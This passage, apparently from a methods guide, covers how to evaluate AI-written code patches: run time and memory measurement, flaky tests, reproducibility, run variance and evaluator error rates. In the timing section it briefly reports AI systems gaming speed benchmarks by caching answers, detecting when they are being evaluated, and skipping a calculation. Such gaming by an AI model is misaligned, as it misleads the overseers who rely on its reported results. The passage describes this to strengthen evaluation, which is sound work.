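
Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults. If a candidate is wrong on only one of the million possible bills, a sample of 300 has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of including it. The evaluator should add cases at the edges of the valid range, such as one cent split among ten people, and report them separately, because they are not part of the random sample. For a function as small as `split_bill`, the evaluator could also run all million bills.

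## Measuring run time, memory and other resource use

A candidate that splits all million bills correctly may still be a poor solution because it uses far more time or memory than the job needs. The dealing patch, the version of `split_bill` below, makes a list with one entry for every cent and deals the entries out to the diners in turn.

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    cents = [1] * total
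    return [sum(cents[i::people]) for i in range(people)]
```

The dealing patch returns the same shares as the reference patch on every bill, but it handles every cent on the bill, while the reference patch does one division and hands out at most nine leftover cents to a party of ten. For a bill of 100,000 cents, the dealing patch's list alone takes up about 800 kilobytes. The two tests use bills of 1,000 and 900 cents, which both versions process too quickly for anyone to notice a difference.

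### Running cost and production cost

The changed program uses time and memory every time somebody runs it. Producing the patch uses the model's tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), working time and money, but only once. The result profile should list these two kinds of resource use separately, because a patch that took few resources to produce can still need a lot of time or memory to run.

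When the evaluator chooses among finished candidates, the only cost that matters is the cost of running them, because the money to produce them has already been spent. The evaluation should include production cost when someone is deciding which AI system to use or how many candidates to request. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a leaderboard for very long tasks, which lists each system's average cost and working time per task beside its score.

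Deciding whether to pay for more optimisation requires comparing its cost with the running costs it would save. Suppose another round of work costs $40 and saves 0.2 seconds of processor time per run, and an hour of processor time costs five cents. At a million runs a month, the saving is about $2.80 a month, so the work takes over a year to pay for itself. At a billion runs a month, the work pays for itself in about half a day.

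A single attempt is a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses or how fast its code runs. The figures in *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up code, imply that two attempts by the same model typically differ by a factor of about two in tokens used. The speedups typically differ by a factor of 1.8 for one of the tested models and 4.7 for another.

### Taking the measurements

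The evaluator needs a workload, which is a set of inputs on which to time the program. The workload has to spend most of its time in the changed code. If a test spends 90% of its time preparing data, a patch that doubles the speed of the rest shortens the whole test by only 5%.

Ordinary correctness tests are often poor workloads for measuring speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran human developers' speed improvements from three benchmarks. The median reduction in run time was 0.03% in SWE-Perf, which uses the projects' existing unit tests as workloads, and over 50% in GSO and SWE-fficiency, which use workloads designed to measure speed.

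The workload should also include inputs of several sizes. On a bill of ten cents, the dealing patch shows no obvious problem, but its run time grows with the size of the bill, while the reference patch's run time hardly changes.

Before timing a program, the evaluator runs it a few times and discards the results, because early runs include one-time work such as loading libraries. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) made at least five warm-up runs and stopped when the last four times varied by less than 8%, or after twelve runs. Warming up hides the time the program takes to start. If people start it afresh for every use, as they do with many command-line tools, the evaluator should time cold starts too.

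The evaluator then repeats the workload within one process, because a single call may be too short to time. It also repeats the whole procedure in several fresh processes, because conditions such as memory layout change from one process to the next.

A candidate could cheat on repeated runs by storing its answer on the first run and returning it on the others. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, caught AI systems trying this, as well as code that inspected the running program to detect whether it was being evaluated. They added checks that reject both. Another defence is to use new inputs on each repetition, the same ones for every candidate. The timer should run outside the candidate's environment, where the candidate can't alter it. A timer there also counts the environment's start-up time, so the workload has to be long enough to make that time negligible.

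Each measure in the table leaves something out, so the evaluator should record more than one.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | Whether the patch or a busy machine caused the delay |
| Instruction count | How many instructions the processor executed | Time spent waiting for memory, disks or the network |
| Peak memory | The most memory the program held at once | How long the program held it |
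| Time-weighted memory | The average amount held during the run | Short spikes that could exhaust the machine's memory |

Instruction counts vary less between runs than wall-clock times because other programs competing for the processor hardly affect them. But they can be misleading when a program divides its work among several cores, since it may execute more instructions in total and still finish sooner.

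Finally, the evaluator calculates the speedup by dividing the original program's run time by the candidate's. Both should run on the same machine, because a speedup on one machine may not appear on another. For a bug fix, the original may crash or stop early on the inputs that matter. The evaluator can then use inputs that both versions handle correctly, such as bills that divide evenly, or compare the candidate's run time with that of the reference patch.

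A solution must be correct before it gets any credit for speed. Ma and colleagues saw an AI system speed up a function in the data library pandas by returning the table unchanged instead of doing the calculation.

### How much correct patches differ in speed

Evaluations of bug fixes rarely measure speed. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed different correct patches for the same bug. They gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max the same simple agent program and bugs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent bugs. After merging patches that differed only in comments or layout, they had 262 bugs with at least two different correct solutions, counting the developers' own.

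The workload was the bug's fail-to-pass test. Peng and colleagues repeated it enough times that the fastest solution took four to eight seconds, about 16,000 times for the median bug, and ran each patch in five fresh processes. The patches showed statistically significant differences in instruction count for 110 of the 262 bugs (41.98%) and in wall-clock time for 91 (34.73%). About 13 bugs would meet their significance threshold by chance if no patches differed, so most of these differences are probably real.

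Most differences in resource use among patches for the same bug are small. Peng and colleagues measure the spread by the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the patches' average resource use divided by the mean of those averages. For instruction count, the median was 0.21%, though the largest was 132.68%.

The relative standard deviation uses only each patch's average, so it can't show whether a difference between patches is real. Suppose one patch averages 5.00 seconds and another averages 5.05. If repeated runs of each patch stay within a hundredth of a second of its average, the second patch is almost certainly slower. If the runs range from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, the gap could easily be chance, yet the relative standard deviation is the same.

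Analysis of variance solves this by comparing the differences between patches with the differences between runs of the same patch. The classical version assumes that every patch's run times vary by the same amount. Peng and colleagues had no reason to expect that, so they used Welch's version, which drops the assumption. Welch's version also accounts for the number of patches, so the same threshold can apply to a bug with two solutions and a bug with five.

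For one bug in the data library xarray, the relative standard deviation among five patches was only 0.075%. The patches used two strategies, and Welch's test found a significant difference between every pair with different strategies but none between patches with the same strategy. No user would notice a difference that small, so the result profile should give the size of a difference as well as its significance.

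The next table compares the models' speed with their success at fixing bugs. Its middle column covers the 211 bugs that all four models fixed. A figure below 100% means the model's patch used fewer instructions than the developers' patch.

| Model | Bugs fixed, of 339 | Instructions relative to the developers' patch | Share of fastest patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.32% | 99.33% | 15.0% |
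| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.19% | 100.71% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.01% | 98.93% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.42% | 99.07% | 26.3% |

Peng and colleagues describe the models' ranking by speed as nearly the reverse of their ranking by bugs fixed. The reversal is exact when speed is measured by the share of fastest patches. It is less clear when speed is measured by average instruction count, because Claude Opus 5 then beats Qwen 3.8 Max on both speed and bugs fixed.

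This is weak evidence that models that fix more bugs write slower code. Four models would rank in exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed only two more bugs than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the average instruction counts are within 2% of each other. The results support the more modest conclusion that a model's success rate does not predict how fast its patches run.

#### A dependency that came back

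One of the larger differences came from a function in the astronomy library Astropy that checks whether an installed package is recent enough. Astropy's developers had stopped using a large component called `pkg_resources` to compare version numbers, which cut the library's loading time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. The change introduced a bug, and the task was to fix it.

The developers kept the lighter method and restored a step that cleaned up version numbers before comparing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max went back to `pkg_resources` for every comparison, and Claude Opus 5 used it only when the lighter method failed. All the patches passed the test.

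| Patch | Instructions | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.8 billion | 3.97 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 billion | 5.49 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 Max | 103.4 billion | 9.15 s |

The problem was visible in the timings, but only by reading the patches could one see that three models had undone the developers' earlier decision. The measurements also left out the loading overhead that had prompted that decision, because the component would load during the warm-up.

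#### What the study left out

Peng and colleagues started with 1,000 tasks. They excluded 368 with more than one fail-to-pass test, 87 whose test could not run repeatedly in one process (for example, because each run left rows in a database), and 206 whose test used files, the network or other input and output. Of the remaining 339, 77 did not yield two different correct solutions.

The results therefore cover only in-memory calculations in Python projects. They give little information about patches that send too many database queries or download the same file twice, which can slow a program far more than extra instructions do. The fail-to-pass tests were written to check correctness, so they may use inputs too small to expose a patch like the dealing patch.

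### Comparing a candidate with an expert

A speedup of 1.2 may be excellent for one program and poor for another, depending on how much room there was for improvement. SWE-fficiency accounts for this by comparing the candidate with a human expert. Each of its 498 tasks comes from a change that developers made to speed up one of nine Python libraries. The AI system gets the library before that change and a slow workload, and has to make the workload faster without breaking the library's tests. The speedup ratio is

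speedup ratio = candidate's speedup / expert's speedup.

If the expert made the program 5 times faster and the candidate made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A ratio of 1 means the candidate matched the expert.

A patch that fails the tests is scored as if it had changed nothing. Its speedup counts as 1, so its ratio in this example is 1 / 5 = 0.2, only slightly less than the 0.24 for a correct patch. A correct patch that slowed the program to 0.9 times its original speed would score 0.18, less than the broken one. The rule may suit a benchmark of optimisation skill, but somebody deciding whether to merge a patch should reject the broken one and look at the ratio only for the others.

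Ma and colleagues combine an AI system's ratios into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1 / ratio over all tasks. They raise any ratio below 0.001 to that value, but a few very low ratios can still dominate the result. If a system matched the expert on 497 tasks and changed nothing on one where the expert had achieved a thousandfold speedup, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33.

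Ma and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225. It still had the highest score among the eight systems that Chen and colleagues compared using public results up to 30 April 2026. These are the top four:

| Model | Score (harmonic mean) | Median ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
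| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat the experts on over half of the tasks, but its score of 0.155 suggests that it was far behind them. Ranking these four models by score gives the reverse of ranking them by how often they beat the expert. Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the eight systems' scores. The harmonic mean is reasonable for a user who cares most about avoiding bad failures, but it is a misleading description of a typical patch.

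Newer models have replaced all four. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a higher *SWE-fficiency* score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, but a listing there is weaker evidence than a score with published patches that others can rerun.

The program that directs the model can matter as much as the model. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. After each attempt, the system tested and timed the patch and prompted the model to continue, for up to five rounds. On a sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, 74% of patches matched the expert, compared with 26% for the same model in a standard agent program. This share is a different measure from the harmonic mean, so it can't be compared with the scores in the table. Production cost was again a constraint, as most of the tasks used up their $5 budget within one or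 two rounds.

Some benchmarks replace the ratio with a pass mark. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives full credit for an optimisation step only if the code is correct and faster than a set threshold. Of its 4,068 recorded steps, 94.3% were correct, and 88.2% of those that missed full credit were correct but too slow. A step that just misses the threshold therefore gets the same result as one that brings no speedup. For this reason, *Multi-step SWE* also reports the speedups, but it counts any slowdown of a function as no change.

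### Measuring memory

SWE-fficiency measures only time, and a patch can make code faster by using more memory, for example by storing results for reuse. Sarıkayak and colleagues measured both time and memory on 102 tasks from three Python data libraries, based on improvements made by the libraries' developers. For memory, they recorded the peak and the time-weighted average, both measured above the level the program held before the workload began.

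Suppose a program holds 100 extra megabytes of memory for one second and 10 megabytes for the next nine seconds. Its peak is 100 megabytes and its time-weighted average is 19. If a patch makes it run for another ten seconds at 10 megabytes, the average falls to 14.5, even though the program is slower and never uses less memory than before. The average is therefore useful only when reported with the peak and the run time.

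Tracking memory slows a program down, so the evaluator should measure memory and run time in separate runs. Sarıkayak and colleagues used Python's built-in memory tracker, which can miss memory that compiled parts of a library request directly from the operating system. They ran each workload in several fresh containers and counted a change only if it was at least twice as large as the measurement noise.

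The developers' patches measurably improved run time on 93.1% of the tasks and peak memory on 70.6%. Working as agents, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote correct patches for 84% to 94% of the tasks but measurably changed run time on only 14.7% to 17.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 measurably changed peak memory on two tasks, and the other two models on none. The comparison favours the developers, because Sarıkayak and colleagues chose the tasks from the developers' successes, and the models are no longer the newest. But the choice of tasks alone can't easily explain such a wide gap in memory.

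On tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a measurable effect on run time in this study, its average speedup was 25.29, higher than the developers' 15.48, but a few exceptional tasks produced that figure. One was an xarray function that processes data in overlapping windows. In a separate single-attempt test, the model's speedup on this function grew with input size and reached about 100. An evaluator should therefore report how often a system improved its use of each resource, as well as by how much.

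### Scoring improvements that tests and timers miss

Developers also change code to make it easier to maintain, without altering what it does or how fast it runs. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 188 such tasks from real Python projects. The benchmark checks the text of the code against 92 fixed rules on documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and logic patterns, and does not measure run time or memory.

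A candidate must first pass checks that it has kept the original behaviour. Its score is then the change in the percentage of rules that the code satisfies. The logic category has 14 rules, one of which limits how deeply a program may nest its loops and conditions. A candidate that brings the code within that limit and changes nothing else gains 1/14, or about 7.1 percentage points.

Xue and colleagues tested eight combinations of agent program and model, five times on each task. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only 70.0% of its valid outputs pass the behaviour checks. Among the outputs that passed, the average gain in logic patterns ranged from 0.0 to 1.3 points across the eight combinations, compared with 1.5 for the developers' own changes. Several combinations did better than the developers in other categories. The differences are small, since 1.5 points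 is about a fifth of one logic rule per task.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time and need no AI judge, but they check only the form of the code. A rule can require every function to have a description, but it doesn't check whether the description is true. The dealing patch would probably do well under the logic rules because it is two lines long and has no deep nesting.

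## Measuring whether the verdict repeats

Checking a program's text against fixed rules gives the same answer every time, but running the program may not. The last measurement in the result profile is whether the verdict repeats, which involves three separate questions:

- Can someone else rebuild the environment and run the candidate in it?
- Does the same candidate get the same verdict again?
- Does the AI system succeed again when it starts the task afresh?

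We learn about a candidate program by rebuilding the environment and rerunning the tests. Starting the AI system afresh or rewording the request produces a new program, so we learn about the system instead.

A candidate's own randomness can change its verdict. The lottery patch for `split_bill` draws a diner at random for each leftover cent:

```python
import random

def split_bill(total, people):
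    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    shares = [share] * people
    for _ in range(left):
        shares[random.randrange(people)] += 1
    return shares
```

Splitting a bill of 1,100 cents evenly among three people leaves two cents over. When each leftover cent is assigned to a diner at random, the same diner gets both one time in three and pays 368 cents while the others pay 366. A test of the requested behavior (the shares add up to the bill and differ by at most a cent) therefore fails in a third of runs and passes in the rest.

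### Fixing what can vary

Evaluators usually store the environment as a Docker image, a snapshot of the operating system, libraries and test programs, built from a recipe called a Dockerfile. If the Dockerfile lists a library without a version, it can produce a different image next month. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of success in rebuilding an image. The new image may be identical to the original bit for bit, it may contain the same components at the same versions, or the build may merely finish without an error. An evaluator needs at least the same versions. It is safest to keep the image itself and record its digest, although images are large and usually run on only one type of processor.

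The evaluator should also keep the clock, random seeds and network access the same in every run. A test that dates a payment "tomorrow" may fail on the last day of the month. Python can list a set of words in a different order each time it starts, unless the evaluator fixes its hash seed. A test that downloads a file depends on a website that may change or disappear.

Yan, Wang and colleagues used settings of this kind in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) to evaluate AI-written tests. Each run started from a fresh copy of the project, with no network, a fixed hash seed and a time limit on every test. They counted an AI-written test as stable only if an independent second run reproduced its result. They excluded runs in which the test program printed nothing, so that failures caused by a busy machine would not count as wrong answers. An evaluator of patches can't exclude such runs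 as freely, because the patch may have caused the missing output.

Fixing a seed makes a verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. With one fixed seed, the lottery patch returns the same shares for the 1,100-cent bill in every run. There is a two-in-three chance that those shares are acceptable, in which case the evaluator passes the patch every time, even though other seeds would produce unacceptable shares. It is better to use several seeds and record them all, so that the runs differ but anyone can repeat each one exactly.

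### Finding the flaky tests

Before testing any candidate, the evaluator should run the tests several times on the original program and on the reference patch. If a test's result changes between runs of the same version, the candidate can't be the cause.

Even if each test rarely fails by chance, a large suite can fail often. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs. The probability that a correct candidate passes all of them is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. SWE-bench requires every listed test to pass, so under its rule the evaluator would reject about 18% of correct candidates.

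A failure rate of one in 1,000 is realistic for a flaky test. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, 2025) ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. A suite with 200 such tests would be unusual, since no release had more than 27. But 13 of the 62 failed in over a tenth of runs, and one test like that makes a suite fail more often than 100 tests that each fail once in 1,000 runs.

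Frequent failures show up after a few runs, but rare ones are hard to find in advance. If a test fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this is 4.9% after 50 runs, 9.5% after 100 and 63.2% after 1,000. Kim and colleagues warn that the formula holds only if the runs are independent. Failures may cluster, for instance when the machine is busy, and then even 1,000 runs may not produce one.

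*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates that one rerun is usually enough to show that a failure was flaky, while checking in advance whether a test is flaky takes about 170 reruns for 95% confidence. The evaluator can therefore look for tests that are often flaky beforehand and check the rarely flaky ones when they fail.

### When a test fails only sometimes

The browser project Chromium reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the test does not block the build (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*). This rule is practical for a project with about 200,000 tests and hundreds of changes a day, but it hides faults that appear only sometimes. The table compares it with other rules. The middle column covers only the test on the 1,100-cent bill, and the right-hand column covers the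 suite of 200 slightly flaky tests.

| Rule | Lottery patch accepted (wrongly) | Correct patch rejected (wrongly) |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 67% | 18% |
| Rerun a failed test up to five times, accept any pass | 99.9% | almost never |
| Run three times, take the majority for each test | 74% | 0.06% |
| Run six times, require every pass | 9% | 70% |

None of these rules does well in both columns, because none uses the reference patch. A better procedure is to rerun any failed test, say, 20 times on both the candidate and the reference patch. The lottery patch would fail about seven times and the reference patch not at all, so the fault must be in the candidate. A merely flaky test would fail about equally often on both. The profile can then give the counts, such as "failed 7 of 20 runs, reference 0 of 20".

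This comparison starts only after a failure, and the lottery patch passes a single run two times in three. Candidates close to acceptance should therefore get more full runs, each with a different seed. In ten runs, the lottery patch would fail at least once 98% of the time.

Deleting every test with a history of flakiness would also miss real faults. In Chromium, Haben and colleagues found that more than a third of regression faults were caught by tests that had been flaky at some other time. They counted a failure as a fault only if the test failed on every rerun, so their data can't show how many intermittent faults this rule missed.

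### Replaying archived evaluations

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently old verdicts repeat when patches are evaluated again. They used patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent and compares the versions on SWE-bench Verified. The archive held 6,006 evaluations, each covering one version's patch for one task. They replayed 1,929 of these six times each, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core.

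Almost all the verdicts repeated. The three runs with full processing power disagreed with each other in only two evaluations, both of the same task. Cutting the processor time changed the majority verdict in those two and no others. In another 23 evaluations, all six runs agreed with each other but contradicted the archive:

| Evaluations | Project | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Astropy | A later correction had removed one of the required tests |
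| 9 | Sphinx | The required tests fetch a web page, and the replay had no network |
| 7 | Django | Unknown |

When Ding and colleagues repeated the whole replay on a second machine, the patches in the seven Django evaluations failed all 42 runs with database errors, after passing all 42 on the first machine. The six unanimous runs per evaluation had therefore shown only that the verdict was stable on one machine. An evaluator who wants to claim more should run at least one replay on another machine.

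Rebuilding the images also changed the majority verdict in 16 of the 1,929 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of these, all from Astropy, went from failing every run to passing every run. The old and new images contained different versions of the test program pytest, but Ding and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause.

None of these differences changed the choice of the best agent version or the ranking of three variants of the system, the two decisions examined. But the margins were wide. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to alter that choice. Seven changes in the right places would have been enough to alter the order of the top two variants. 23 verdicts did change, but none were for the lower-ranked of the two. A change in about 1% of verdicts could still reverse a closer comparison, and a rate that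 low does not show that the verdict on any single candidate would repeat.

Ding and colleagues could not determine whether blocking the network during grading makes an evaluator reject 3% or more of the patches it had previously accepted. They replayed 281 accepted patches from SWE-Bench Pro, but the block changed the grading conditions for only 59, all written in Go. The evaluator accepted all 59 again. With no rejections, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rejection rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%, so a rate of 3% remains possible. Ruling it out would take 99 such patches without a rejection. An extension to 63 more Go tasks was also inconclusive because the reference patch crashed in one run on one task, and the study plan allowed no such failures. Ding and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how many times to run the reference patch to exclude unstable tasks before the real measurements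 begin.

Ding and colleagues did find wrong rejections in a smaller test of 11 specially chosen tasks. They replaced the network with a store of the packages that each task's reference patch needs. The reference patches all passed, but 6 of 15 accepted patches from AI systems failed because they used other versions of those packages. All six passed once the evaluator supplied the versions they needed. Anyone running an evaluator offline should therefore test its environment on several accepted patches before relying on it.

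### Resource limits while the AI system works

Cutting processor time hardly affected finished patches in that study. Limits can matter more while an AI system is still working, because they determine which approaches it can try. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, agent program and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

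Part of the difference came from crashes. Under strict enforcement, the machine stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, and 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error. That rate fell to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without limits. But the score changed no more than chance would explain up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

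Above that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the model was now solving tasks it could not solve before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large libraries and run out of memory under tight limits. Others write the calculation themselves and stay within the limits. A test with strict limits therefore favors methods that use few resources, while one with generous limits comes closer to measuring whether the system can solve the task by any means.

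Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources met that condition. Extra resources had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

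Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. However, the score no longer reflects how efficiently a system uses resources. In the maintainers' runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

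Terminal-Bench's new version numbers also show what a change to the benchmark requires. If the first number changes, the AI systems have to attempt the tasks again, as they did for 4.0. If the second changes, the evaluator only has to regrade the existing solutions. If only the third changes, the old results remain valid.

### Starting the task afresh

A stable verdict on one patch is little help in predicting what the AI system will produce next time. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each result by its AUROC on flights the agents never saw. When they reran a delivered program, its score changed by at most about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. Scores from fresh runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, around fifty times as much.

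Six combinations of agent program and model each ran 52 times. Their average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical variation between runs of one combination. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Yet keeping the best of three attempts that followed the task's rules reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, so a few attempts can be worth making even when they are too few to show which system is better.

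Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same variation on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two agent programs and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely token, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the servers cause small differences.

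Small differences between attempts can decide whether a model solves a task. In two attempts at a Django task at temperature 0, a model produced the same first 93 tokens. In one attempt it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of runs needed to compare two systems depends on how much their scores vary. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the gain to detect, both in percentage points. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, each system needs about

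n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

runs of the whole benchmark. The median s in the study was 1.5, so a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point gain takes 36. With one run of each, only a gain of about 6 points would be detectable. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task and that DeepSWE uses four. Five runs would detect a gain of about 2.7 points if s were again 1.5, but scores on a benchmark with fewer tasks usually vary more.

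The three models in the study are weaker than the current leading ones, and the results of a system that solves nearly every task have less room to vary between runs. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance differences between attempts, so they can't show whether a system that leads on these 500 tasks would also lead on others.

Two measures describe what repeated attempts achieve. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an AI system makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate

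pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and average each over all tasks. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 60%. For two attempts, there are 45 possible pairs, of which 6 contain only failures and 15 only successes, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%.

With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts is correct, so a team that requests five candidates can hope to match that figure only if its evaluator recognises a correct one. If the evaluator accepts a wrong patch, the team could end up using that instead. Pass^5 is more relevant to a team that lets the system work unattended, because it counts a task as solved only if every attempt is correct.

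## Checking the evaluator against known answers and human reviewers

An evaluator can give the same wrong verdict on every run, as the developers' two tests for `split_bill` do when they reject the correct last-diners patch. The people running an evaluation can find such errors by testing the evaluator on patches whose correct verdict they already know. When the request doesn't settle which verdict is right, they need human reviewers.

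### Four checks before the first real candidate

Before trusting an evaluator, its operators should confirm that

- the unchanged program fails;
- the reference patch passes;
- correct solutions that differ from the reference patch also pass;
- plausible wrong solutions fail.

The first two checks are quick and mostly catch setup errors. If the unchanged program passes, the fail-to-pass tests may never have run. If the reference patch fails, the environment or the list of required tests probably has an error. But an evaluator can pass both checks and still misjudge most other patches, as many of the AI-written tests that Lu and colleagues studied did.

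The next table applies all four checks to two ways of evaluating `split_bill`. One uses the developers' two tests. The other draws 300 random bills and checks that the shares add up to the bill and differ from each other by at most a cent.

| Known patch | Correct verdict | Developers' two tests | Direct check on 300 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged program | fail | fail | fail |
| Reference patch | pass | pass | pass |
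| Last-diners patch | pass | fail (wrong) | pass |
| Dealing patch | pass | pass | pass |
| Lump-sum patch | fail | pass (wrong) | fail |
| Extra-cent patch | fail | fail | fail |
| Lottery patch | fail | pass in a third of runs | fail |

Nobody could tell the two methods apart from the first two rows. (The dealing patch should pass because these checks cover only correctness, not memory use.)

Correct alternatives are not hard to find. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' patches. They advise collecting patches that behave differently, because several versions of the same solution test the evaluator only once. Wrong patches can come from earlier failed attempts or be made by adding a fault to a correct patch.

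Patches also have to be judged correct or incorrect by a rule that does not simply repeat the test results. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives an AI adjudicator the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, but not the test results. A patch that fixes the issue as described counts as correct even if it would fail tests over details the issue never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message. In that case, the adjudicator reports the tests as overspecified.

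Sometimes the request does not make clear whether a patch is correct, as in 51 of the 77 differences that the PatchDiff study examined by hand. Experienced developers can also disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches from older repair tools, with five judgments per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Forcing a verdict on disputed patches would make disagreement about the request look like an error by the evaluator. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an "uncertain" label and reporting how many patches carry it. The operators can calculate the evaluator's error rates without the uncertain patches, then recalculate them with all of those patches counted as correct and again with all of them counted as wrong.

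Labels from earlier studies can be wrong. Researchers ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier studies had labelled correct, and the tests contradicted 16 of the labels. Inspection showed that ten of those 16 labels were wrong and the other six were right.

### What the error rates do to a score

Suppose the known patches show that an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong candidates and rejects 15% of correct ones. The table shows what the evaluator would report, on average, for three AI systems that each submit 100 candidates.

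| Correct candidates | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Reported as correct | Accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 4 | 55 | 93% |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 85% |
| 20 | 17 | 8 | 25 | 68% |

The evaluator understates the strongest system's results and overstates the weakest's, although its error rates are the same for both. This happens because a system with more correct candidates has more that can be wrongly rejected and fewer that can be wrongly accepted. The evaluator rejects nine of the strongest system's 60 correct candidates and accepts four of its 40 wrong ones, so the reported total is five too low. For the weakest system, it rejects three correct candidates and accepts eight wrong ones, so the total is five too high. For a system with 40 correct candidates, the two kinds of error cancel, and the reported total is right even though 12 individual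 verdicts are wrong.

With known error rates, the operators can undo this distortion. Rearranging the earlier formula for a system's expected score gives the true rate p from the reported pass rate m, the false-acceptance rate f and the false-rejection rate g:

p = (m − f) / (1 − f − g).

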